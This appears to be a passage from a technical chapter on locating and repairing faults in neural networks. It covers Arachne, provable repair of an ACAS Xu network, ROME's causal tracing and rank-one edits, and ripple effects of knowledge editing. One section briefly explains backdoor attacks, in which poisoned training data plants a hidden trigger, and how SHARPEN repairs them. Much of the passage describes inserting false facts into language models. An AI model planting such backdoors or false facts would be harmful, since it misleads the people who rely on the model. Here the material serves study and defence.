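Testing a method for locating faults requires a fault whose position is known. Sohn and colleagues created one by adding noise to a single weight until at least 0.1% of the network's test answers changed. In a network that classified pictures of clothing, Arachne ranked the altered weight above 99.5% of the others on average. Ranking by the gradient alone placed it above 92.4%. In practice, many weights contribute to a mistake together, and there is no known location to check against. Sohn and colleagues leave open whether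 a trained network that makes mistakes contains a fault at all, since some mistakes are expected.

They also tried to repair a small classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The classifier's most common mistake was to label cats as dogs. Arachne corrected 83% of these mistakes in the pictures used for the repair and 71% in a held-out test. But with α at 10, accuracy on cats rose by 40 percentage points while accuracy on dogs fell by 37. With α at 1, the changes were only 5.7 and 3.8 points. The repair seems mostly to have moved the boundary between cats and dogs, without making the network much better at telling them apart.

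Errors of mixed types were harder to repair. When Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne a random tenth of the classifier's errors, it corrected 10.8% of them but made about 3% of the previously correct answers wrong. The classifier ended with about 14 more errors than before.

*REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to a transformer that classifies images. It examines the MLP block in the last layer and multiplies both of Arachne's measures for each weight by a score for the neuron the weight connects to. The score is high if the neuron is strongly active on failing inputs and its activity varies differently on failing and passing inputs.

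Across 18 types of error, REPTRAN corrected 74.7% of the target errors in unseen images, compared with 17.1% for Arachne. REPTRAN changed 472 weights and Arachne about 11. The number of weights does not explain the difference, since changing 472 random weights corrected only 8.3% of the errors. REPTRAN also made more correct answers wrong, 1.5% compared with 0.2%.

These percentages refer to groups of very different sizes. In its most successful case, REPTRAN corrected about 20 of 21 target errors but made the model misclassify roughly 80 of the about 9,100 images it had classified correctly (0.9%). REPTRAN may also have corrected other errors by chance, which these two measures do not count. Even so, such a repair makes sense only if the target error is much more serious than an ordinary one.

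### Turning a repair into a linear program

A search like Arachne's cannot prove that no better repair exists, and it guarantees nothing about untested inputs. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) obtain both kinds of guarantee by restricting the repair to one layer and writing it as a linear program. A linear program is a problem of finding the best values for variables that must satisfy linear inequalities, and standard software can solve very large ones.

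The four-weight example shows the idea. Suppose the cat's score must be at most 0.4 and each dog's at least 0.6. If Δ1 to Δ4 are the changes to the weights, the requirements are

1.5Δ1 + 4Δ2 + Δ3 + Δ4 ≤ −0.6

4Δ1 + 2Δ4 ≥ −0.4

Δ3 + 2Δ4 ≥ 0

The solver minimizes the total change, |Δ1| + |Δ2| + |Δ3| + |Δ4|. It lowers w2 by 0.15, to −0.1, and leaves the rest unchanged. The search found the same repair, but the solver also proves that no smaller total change would work.

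Earlier layers are harder to repair. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Changing a weight in an earlier layer changes both the units' values and which units output zero, so the network's output no longer changes in proportion to the weight.

Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two effects by making two copies of the network. The first copy never changes and determines only which units are on. The second copy computes the values, and the repair changes one of its layers. The output is then linear in the changes to that layer, so a linear program can find the smallest repair. If the program has no solution, no change to that layer of the second copy can meet the requirements.

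The method can also cover infinitely many inputs. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input, so if the requirement holds at the corners, it holds everywhere inside. In one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's examples, a network has a single input, and its output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5. The actual output is −0.5 at 0.5, −1 at 1 and −1 at 1.5, and is linear in between. Changing one weight by 0.2 moves these values to −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, so the output meets the requirement for every input in the range.

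### A collision-avoidance network

Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a neural network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The network has seven layers and 13,350 parameters. It takes five numbers that describe the position and movement of two aircraft and selects one of five advisories for the pilot. One of its safety properties requires it to select one of two particular advisories throughout a certain range of situations. Earlier researchers had shown that the network violated this property.

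The property did not fit the method directly. The situations span five dimensions, but for networks of this size the available software could find the linear regions only in two, so Sotoudeh and Thakur chose ten flat, two-dimensional slices that contained violations. A linear program also cannot express "one advisory or the other", so at each corner they required whichever of the two permitted advisories the network already scored higher. Any network that meets this stricter requirement on a slice also satisfies the original property there.

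The repair took 21.2 seconds and covered more than 150,000 corner points. It was possible only in the last layer because the linear programs for the other layers had no solution. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the result with fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on a sample of points from the slices.

| | Provable repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The ten slices | Property proved everywhere | 181 sampled points wrong, up from 3 |
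| 5,466 violations elsewhere | 290 remained | 216 remained |
| 5,466 correct points elsewhere | None broken | 650 broken |
| Time | 21.2 seconds | Stopped after 78 minutes |

The guarantee applies only to the ten slices, which have no volume in a five-dimensional space, just as a sheet with no thickness has no volume in a room. Most violations elsewhere disappeared too, but 290 remained, so the repaired network still violates the property. The repair caused no new errors at 5,466 points, which is good evidence, but not proof, that it did little damage. One can also prove that a network meets a requirement that was badly chosen.

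The smallest change in weights does not guarantee the smallest change in behaviour either. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired the image classifier SqueezeNet so that it correctly classified all 752 photographs in a set that networks often get wrong. The repair reduced its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points, while fine-tuning reduced it by 13 to 15 points.

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) describes REASSURE, a method meant to limit such damage by adding a small patch network for the linear regions that contain the failing inputs. On a simplified version of ACAS Xu, it repaired every faulty region, as did Sotoudeh and Thakur's method.

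### Sixteen repair methods compared

Researchers usually test their repair methods on networks and data they choose themselves, so the published results are hard to compare. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 methods on the same five image classifiers. The smallest had 8 layers and recognised handwritten digits, and the largest had 249 and distinguished 1,000 kinds of object. The researchers used separate images to make each repair, choose the best version and test it, and they repeated each experiment three times.

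They divided the methods by what each one changes. Model-level methods retrain the whole network, usually on extra or carefully selected data. Layer-level methods change chosen layers or add to them, and neuron-level methods, including Arachne, look for particular neurons or weights to change.

| Level | Methods | Errors corrected | Relative change in accuracy | Test answers newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
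| Model | 6 | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Layer | 2 | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Neuron | 8 | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

The methods that did not try to find a faulty part corrected the most errors. Of the 63 combinations of method and network that worked, only 11 corrected more than 5% of the errors without reducing accuracy, and 10 of those were at the model level. The layer-level averages are less informative because they come from only two methods, neither of which was Sotoudeh and Thakur's. One of them, REASSURE, could run on only two of the five networks because it needs several fully connected layers in a row.

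Methods also did worse on larger networks. Arachne corrected 0.34% of the errors on the largest one. GenMuNN, which adapts spectrum-based localisation to weights, corrected no errors on four of the five networks.

Retraining can be much slower, however. Apricot, a model-level method that trains 20 additional networks to guide the repair, corrected over 70% of the errors on handwritten digits but took almost 14 hours, compared with 72 seconds for Arachne. On the largest network, Apricot reduced accuracy by more than 10%.

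You and colleagues also measured robustness, using adversarial attacks that make tiny changes to an image to produce a wrong answer. INNER, a neuron-level method, corrected 21.9% of the digit errors, but the success rate of these attacks rose from about 81% to 99.7%. On a set of face images, the same method reduced unequal treatment of racial groups by about a third. HUDD, a model-level method with some of the largest accuracy gains, made networks less robust in every test. No method did best on every measure, so a repair that passes an accuracy test may still have made the network worse in another respect.

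### Comparing a faulty network with a clean one

Some faults do have a definite cause. In a backdoor attack, someone alters part of the training data so that a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, makes the network give an answer the attacker chose. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, a program that repairs backdoors, vulnerability to adversarial attacks, and unfairness.

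SHARPEN assigns blame using Shapley values, from cooperative game theory. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds to a team's result across every order in which the team could assemble. In a network, the players are the units and the result is the output. This addresses Minsky's objection to scoring parts individually, because it scores each part in combination with others. The exact calculation would take far too long for a large network, so SHARPEN uses an approximation that needs only one backward pass.

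To find a backdoor, SHARPEN gives the same triggered image to the faulty network and a clean one, and compares the contributions of their neurons. It ranks the layers by average difference, then looks in the most suspicious layers for the neurons with the largest differences. Finally, it searches for new weights with CMA-ES, a method that learns during the search which weights should change together.

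SHARPEN beat the best competing method by up to 10.56% for backdoors, 5.78% for adversarial attacks and 11.82% for unfairness, on a score that combines repair success with remaining accuracy. Accuracy usually fell by less than 2%. But as Sun and colleagues describe it, locating a backdoor requires a clean version of the network. Someone who discovers a backdoor often won't have one, and if they did, they could simply use it. The localisation step is therefore better suited to studying backdoors than to repairing a network of unknown origin.

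### When the fault is in the training

All these methods assume that changing the weights is the right repair, but the cause of an error may be in the program that trained them. In the earlier two-weight network, small training steps moved the output from 6 towards its target of 3. With a step size of 0.5, ten times larger, the output goes from 6 to 0, then to about 9.4, and then to about 40. A localisation method would still rank one weight above the other, even though the step size caused the error. Changing a weight could correct the output, but the next round of training would make it wrong again.

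In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) studied faults of this kind. They collected faulty training programs, some from real projects and some that researchers had damaged deliberately. The faults included a wrong learning rate (the step size), a wrong loss function (the formula for the error), an unsuitable activation function, badly chosen initial weights and incorrectly prepared data.

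Most existing tools for finding these faults monitor training for known symptoms. The best of them identified only 31% of the faults on average when judged against one accepted repair for each program. Kim and colleagues then looked for other changes that worked at least as well as the accepted repair. When they counted these as correct too, the best result rose to 61%. Nearly half of the tools' apparent failures may therefore have come from assuming that each fault has only one right repair.

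GPT-4, which is now well behind the best language models, found 91% of the faults when the researchers gave it the faulty program. It could do this because a training program is text written by people, with a named loss function and learning rate, and it resembles many programs in the model's training data. For repairs, choosing new settings at random often worked better than the most advanced software engineering tool, but Kim and colleagues found that GPT models did better than either.

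## Changing where a language model thinks the Eiffel Tower is

Arachne and its successors looked for weights that would correct a whole class of mistakes, such as cats labelled as dogs. Some researchers working on language models took on the narrower task of finding where a network stores one fact and rewriting it there. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to find the layers that matter for a fact. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), then changed one table of weights in one of those layers. In their best-known demonstration, they made a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Many later methods follow the same plan, known as "locate, then edit".

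Most of the test edits inserted false facts. A model is very unlikely to have learned from its training text that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, so if it places the tower there afterwards, the edit must be the reason.

### Damaging the input and restoring one state

Meng and colleagues divide a fact into a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in downtown) and an object (Seattle). They give the model a prompt with the subject and relation, and measure the probability it assigns to the object. Causal tracing compares this probability across three runs:

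- **Clean run:** The model reads the prompt normally, and a program saves all its activations.
- **Corrupted run:** The program adds random noise to the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model can no longer identify the building, so "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
- **Restored run:** The program adds the same noise but puts back one token's saved activations at one layer. The later layers then continue normally from this mixture of damaged and undamaged activations.

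If P is the probability of the correct answer, two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 90% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 50% in the restored run. The total effect is 80 percentage points, and restoring the state recovers 40 of them.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters and is small by current standards. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, from 27% to about 8%. Restoring a single state recovered up to 8.7 points on average, with the largest recovery at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Needle". States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model's answer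 is computed from them.

A state at layer 15 combines the outputs of all the layers before it, so restoring it does not show whether the information came from the MLP blocks or the attention blocks. The researchers therefore restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. They did this ten layers at a time because restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect. At the last token of the subject, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for the attention outputs.

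They also repeated the restoration while holding the MLP blocks' outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring one in a higher layer still worked. Freezing the attention blocks instead did not produce this difference between layers. The early states therefore seem to matter because the MLP blocks in the middle layers later process them.

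Meng and colleagues concluded that these blocks retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it processes "Needle" before "is in downtown". *But is it really in Rome?*, an independent investigation of ROME, points out that the MLP blocks must therefore supply many facts about the Space Needle at once, and that attention must select the relevant one afterwards.

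The same pattern appeared on average in models with up to 20 billion parameters, but there were exceptions. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric". The method also needs strong noise, because weak noise leaves the clean and corrupted runs too similar for a restored state to make a visible difference.

### A table of weights as a memory

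The first table of weights in a GPT-2 MLP block turns a token's activations into a longer list of numbers. The block applies a fixed function to each number, and a second table turns the resulting list into the block's output. ROME changes only the second table, W. It treats W as a memory in which the incoming list k is a key that identifies the subject, and the output v is a value that holds information about it. Looking up a fact means multiplying the two:

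v = Wk

Suppose the memory already holds many pairs. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the values as the columns of V. The derivation assumes that training has made W the best possible memory for these pairs, meaning that it gives the smallest total squared difference between WK and V. Such a W satisfies

WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

The matrix C records how often and how strongly the keys point in each direction.

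To store a new fact with key k\* and value v\*, ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that gives exactly the right value for the new key, Ŵk\* = v\*, and otherwise keeps the squared error on the old pairs as small as possible. The standard method for minimising under a constraint, Lagrange multipliers, gives

ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

where Λ is a column of numbers still to be found. Subtracting the equation for W removes the old values:

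(Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ

Multiplying by the inverse of C then gives the update:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

To find Λ, multiply both sides by k\* and use the constraint:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator is the difference between the value we want and the one the memory currently returns. The change to W is a column multiplied by a row, so every row of the change is a multiple of the same row. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one, which is where the method gets its name.

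The formula does not contain V, so the editor does not need to know what else the memory holds. The editor needs only C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from 100,000 keys that the model produced while processing Wikipedia text.

### Moving the tower in a 2×2 matrix

Suppose keys and values each have two numbers. In a value, the first number is the evidence for Paris and the second is the evidence for Rome. The memory already holds two landmarks:

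- The Louvre has the key (1, 0) and the value (1, 0), so it is in Paris.
- The Colosseum has the key (0, 1) and the value (0, 1), so it is in Rome.

The matrix W with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) stores both perfectly. The Eiffel Tower has the key (1, 0.5), which is closer to the Louvre's. W currently maps this key to the value (1, 0.5), so the model places the tower in Paris. We want W to map it to (0, 1) instead.

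Suppose the Louvre's key occurs four times in the sample text and the Colosseum's once. C then has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), and the calculation is:

C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 0.5)

(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* = 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

Λ = ((0, 1) − (1, 0.5)) / 0.5 = (−2, 1)

Multiplying Λ by (0.25, 0.5) gives a change with the rows (−0.5, −1) and (0.25, 0.5). Adding this change to W gives a new matrix with the rows (0.5, −1) and (0.25, 1.5). The table compares this edit with a simpler one that replaces C with the identity matrix, which treats all directions as equally common.

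| Landmark | Original value | After the ROME edit | After the simpler edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0.5) Paris | (0, 1) Rome | (0, 1) Rome |
| Louvre | (1, 0) Paris | (0.5, 0.25) Paris | (0.2, 0.4) Rome |
| Colosseum | (0, 1) Rome | (−1, 1.5) Rome | (−0.4, 1.2) Rome |

Both edits change where the model places the tower, but the simpler one also changes where it places the Louvre. ROME avoids this by making more of the change in the direction that the text uses less. It still changes both old values, because the tower's key overlaps with both of their keys. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so keys can overlap much less, but it also has far more facts to preserve.

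### Choosing the key and the value

In a real model, ROME first has to find k\* and v\*. To find the key, k\*, it runs the model on several short texts that end with the subject's name and averages the lists that reach W at the last token. Averaging makes the key depend less on the words before the name.

ROME finds the value by using gradient descent on the block's output rather than its weights. It searches for an output that makes the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". It also tries to keep the model's continuations of "The Eiffel Tower is a" unchanged, so that the model still describes it as a tower. This guards against a side effect that Meng and colleagues call essence drift. For example, after a different editing method changed the model's location for Liberty Island to Scotland, the model described the island as a university campus. A full ROME edit takes about two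 seconds.

### What the edits achieved

To test edits, the researchers built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts with rephrased prompts and prompts about similar subjects. An edit to the Eiffel Tower's location should still work when the question is reworded, but the model should continue to place the Louvre in Paris. The table shows some of their results for GPT-2 XL. For the edited statement and its rephrasings, it gives the percentage of cases in which the new answer was more probable than the old one. For similar subjects, it gives the percentage in which the old answer was still more probable.

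| Method | Edited statement | Rephrasings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with small weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, a network trained to propose edits | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning also changed the answer for many similar subjects. Limiting the size of the weight changes mostly prevented this, but made the edit's success depend on how the prompt was worded. ROME did well both at leaving similar subjects alone and at working across different wordings. These scores compare only two answers, so they do not measure whether the edited model writes sensible text. Fifteen volunteers compared passages from models edited by ROME and by the more limited fine-tuning, and found ROME's more consistent with the new fact but somewhat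 less fluent.

The edited model also used the new location in other contexts. Meng and colleagues report that it suggested places in Rome when asked what was near the Eiffel Tower. *But is it really in Rome?* reports, however, that questions about Paris could still lead the model to mention the tower, so the edit had not changed everything that moving the tower should change.

ROME was a research tool for changing one fact at a time, and according to the same investigation, performance declined after about ten edits. The group's next method, MEMIT, can insert thousands of facts. It collects the keys and desired values for a batch, calculates one update that approximately fits them all, and spreads the change over several neighbouring layers.

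A single ROME edit can ruin a model. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* with a tool for inspecting edits. When they edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. Earlier researchers had traced such failures to the denominator in the formula for Λ. The denominator was 0.5 in the 2×2 example, but when it is close to zero, the change to the weights becomes enormous. This tends to happen when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. A similar edit with "Germany" in the middle of the prompt did no such damage, and a corrected version of ROME avoids the problem.

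### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Meng and colleagues also tried their edits at different tokens and layers. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they carried over to rephrasings best around layer 18, within the region that tracing had identified. The tracing and editing results therefore matched when averaged over many facts, which looked like strong evidence that tracing finds where to edit. But both averages can peak in the middle layers even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help decide where to edit that fact.

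In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues made the comparison for each fact separately. They used GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts from CounterFact that it already answered correctly. For each fact and layer, they restored five neighbouring layers at one token at a time, measured the share of the lost probability that this recovered, and took the highest value across tokens. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers, starting from the original model each time.

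Their main measure of success was how much of the possible gain the edit achieved:

(new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

If the probability of the false answer rises from 0.10 to 0.91, for example, the score is 0.81 / 0.90, or 0.9.

Edits were generally no more successful at layers with larger tracing effects, so tracing did not show where to edit. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. For many facts, tracing effects were largest in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing at layer 6 still worked.

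Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing result alone explained 1.6%. Using both factors together raised the total only to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. Because nearly every edit succeeded, there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little when there was more room for improvement. When success meant that the edit also worked on rephrased prompts, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variation, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points.

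### Making the edit resemble the trace

The comparison may have been unfair, because tracing concerns the true answer and the edits insert a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other kinds of edit, each with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. Their example uses the true fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain.

| Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added to the variation explained |
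|---|---|
| Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Make it give the answer it gave in the corrupted run | 1.5 points |
| Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Make it answer "Spain" despite noise on the subject | 3.2 points |

The last edit has little practical use, but it matches causal tracing most closely because it starts from the same damaged input and aims for the same answer. Even for this edit, knowing which layer was edited was far more useful than knowing the tracing result.

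The finding also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero (ablation) instead of restoring them. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where one would most expect tracing to help. The tests covered only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the result could differ in larger models or for other kinds of knowledge.

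Hase and colleagues' result concerns the choice of layer, and they do not conclude that causal tracing is useless. Causal tracing had helped to identify the last token of the subject as a good place to edit, and on average ROME works better there than at other tokens.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong layer

One explanation is that tracing follows information through activations, while an edit changes weights. Restoring a state in layer 16 may bring back the right answer because the state contains information that layer 5 retrieved. The trace then shows where later layers can get the information, which may be in a different layer from the weights that produced it.

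An edit may also override the original fact without correcting it. Since the layers' outputs add up, a strong enough signal for "Rome" from one layer could outweigh the signals for "Paris" from several others. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, but only some of them happen to.

Two studies from 2026 support this explanation. Benz and colleagues examined which words GPT-2 XL ranked highest at each layer as it completed "Elon Musk was born in". In the original model, the first word suggesting South Africa, "Cape", entered the top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced the old fact, we would expect the new answer to emerge at about the same layer as the old one. This was only one example, but the second study tested many edits.

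*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single mask, a pattern for switching off some of the edited weights, can undo many ROME and MEMIT edits. The mask reversed 80% of the edits used to create it and over 70% of others. Applying it during editing cut the success rate from 98% to 38%. The mask worked by removing excessive attention in later layers, so the edits apparently depended on that attention to produce the new answers. One mask should not have been able to reverse so many edits if each had overwritten the fact it was meant to change.

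*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found that LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B have multiple equivalent paths to the same fact, which often skip layers. The paper suggests that this could explain the mismatch between tracing and editing. If information about the Eiffel Tower reaches the answer by several paths, there may not be a single right layer to edit.

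Finally, the two experiments may test different things. "Localised" can mean that someone can read a fact from a few activations, that changing those activations changes the answer, or that changing a few weights alters the fact without disturbing others. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others. In the two-weight network, changing either weight corrected the output, whichever one had caused the error.

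For the same reason, a successful edit is weak evidence that a fact was stored where the edit was made. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* gives an example in which the best possible edits at random locations changed a model's behaviour as effectively as adjusting the whole model.

### Later tests of tracing

Tracing can also point to different layers when only the wording of a prompt changes. Benz and colleagues tried several prompts about each of two landmarks in GPT-2 XL:

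| Prompt | Layer with the largest effect |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

These layers are all in the same general region, so the results are compatible with the average pattern that Meng and colleagues found. But ROME edits a single layer, and the trace does not consistently identify which one to edit. The researchers chose these prompts by hand and present the results as a reason for further study.

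Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applied causal tracing to two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks in place of its answer and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. It can also use words on both sides of a blank, so it might not recall facts in the same place as GPT-2. In both models, though, the tracing again pointed to the MLP blocks in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

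Park and Jo then applied a four-layer MEMIT edit at different depths in each model and compared its success with the tracing effect. The rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures put the layers in the same order, was 0.98 for LLaDA but only 0.33 for Dream. In Dream, edits still worked well in later layers, where the tracing effect had declined. Faulty tracing probably doesn't explain this, because two other methods of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models.

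The 0.98 is consistent with Hase and colleagues' findings. It compares averages for each group of layers, so it shows that tracing can identify a good region for editing facts in general, but not that tracing a particular fact helps to choose the layer for that fact. The 0.33 shows that even the averages can fail to match. Park and Jo chose the layers for their other experiments by testing edits directly.

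They also found that a well-placed edit can fail for reasons unrelated to its location. In LLaDA, edits succeeded for 92% of one-token answers in CounterFact. On a second set of facts with longer answers, they succeeded for 59.5% of two-token answers and 26.5% of four-token answers. MEMIT had prepared each edit for a completely blank answer, but the model fills in longer answers gradually, passing through half-finished states that the edit was not designed for. For example, a model edited to answer "trance" could produce "dance" instead, getting only the ending right. Preparing the edit for half-finished answers as well restored much of the lost performance without changing which layers were edited.

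*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (Chung, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result. The model studied was Qwen2-Audio, which answers spoken questions using an audio encoder that converts speech into activations and passes them to a language model. For each part, the researchers traced the first and last words of the subject, then edited the three layers with the largest effects. The scores average success on the edited statement, on rephrasings and on similar subjects.

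| Part of the model | Word of the subject | Largest effect | Second largest | Third largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder | First | 71.70 | 73.34 | 73.34 |
| Audio encoder | Last | 71.05 | 70.76 | 68.49 |
| Language model | First | 51.77 | 32.33 | 51.54 |
| Language model | Last | 56.47 | 57.63 | 63.88 |

In the audio encoder, the first word had the larger tracing effect and gave better edits at every layer tested. Chung and colleagues conclude that tracing is a useful guide to where to edit. Their results support this better for choosing a word than for choosing a layer. For the last word in the language model, the layer with the largest effect gave the worst of the three scores. Chung and colleagues also did not report edits at layers with small effects, so it is unclear whether the layers that tracing identified were better than the rest.

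Some researchers now choose the layer in other ways. *Fisher-Driven Adaptive Locating for Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) selects layers by Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its weights, and reports better results with several editing methods. Others reuse a setting that worked before. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, made its ROME edits at a software library's default layer, without causal tracing.

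## What else should change when one fact is corrected

Suppose a system lists Lena as a citizen of France, and someone corrects this to Japan. The answer to "Who is the head of state of Lena's country?" should also change, but her date of birth should stay the same. It is less clear whether her husband's citizenship should change.

When someone asks a rule-based system who Lena's head of state is, the inference engine works out the answer from her citizenship and the facts about Japan. Correcting one fact is therefore enough, unless someone has saved the old conclusion as a separate fact. A language model has no inference engine. Its training text may have stated both a fact and many of its consequences. An edit adjusts the weights until one answer changes, but nothing then recomputes the answers that should change with it.

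### Six tests around one edit

Researchers call these further changes ripple effects. The early tests of ROME and similar methods covered rephrased questions and similar subjects, but not consequences. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced a benchmark called RippleEdits to fill this gap. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

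| Test | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | "Prince Roger Nelson" has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
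| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, and only questions whose original facts the model knew before the edit. Even so, methods that edit weights averaged between 38% and 66%. They scored at least 86.8% on aliases in every setting, but on GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalisation and about 38% on each kind of composition. It scored only 37.6% on relation specificity, so it often damaged facts about the subject that should have stayed the same.

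On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for randomly chosen facts but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, possibly because more of a model's knowledge depends on them.

The researchers also tried leaving the weights alone and putting the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence that began "Imagine that". This beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The comparison was slightly uneven because each method was tested only on questions about its own successful edits. In a sample of 200 failures on LLaMA, prompting produced a wrong or unrelated new answer in 18% of cases, compared with 34.5% for ROME. More often, the prompted model declined to answer.

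Later researchers have used logical rules to find the consequences of an edit. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses them to guide follow-on edits, and describes logical generalisation as the hardest kind of ripple effect. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) extracts rules automatically and turns them into test questions. For example, the rule that spouses typically share a citizenship leads to a question about the nationality of Valerie Hobson's husband. But the rule has exceptions, so a model may be right not to change a husband's nationality after an edit to his wife's.

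### What an edit request leaves out

The uncertainty about the husband is an example of a general problem. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that an edit request usually doesn't contain enough information to determine what else should change. It lists twelve open problems, several of them familiar from theories of belief revision such as AGM.

Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. The report contradicts the existing belief that they have different nationalities but doesn't establish which one they share, so nobody can specify the correct answer to a question about Obama's nationality.

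A request to edit a model so that it places the Space Needle in London has the same difficulty, because it includes no source or context. If engineers moved the tower last year, old photographs of it still show Seattle, but if the model had been wrong all along, they show London. The edit request is the same in both cases, even though they require different answers to many questions.

Sometimes correcting one fact should change only how probable another claim is. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change the estimated chance that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. It is also unclear whether a language model has one set of beliefs to revise or imitates the differing beliefs of the people who wrote its training text.

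Hase and colleagues warn that high scores on most tests may overstate how well a method repairs real errors. Most tests have the method insert falsehoods, which earlier research had found easier than correcting a model's mistakes.

### An edited model beside a Bayesian reasoner

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate exactly which other facts should change when one was corrected. They took people, places and relations from the database Wikidata and made some facts depend on others. For example, a person's occupation depended on where they had studied. They then generated text about this world and used it to train a small language model (83 million parameters) from scratch. The model memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 facts.

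They gave the same evidence to a Bayesian reasoner, a program that assigns each statement a probability and updates it by the rules of probability. It calculates the chance of an occupation by considering every school the person might have attended:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

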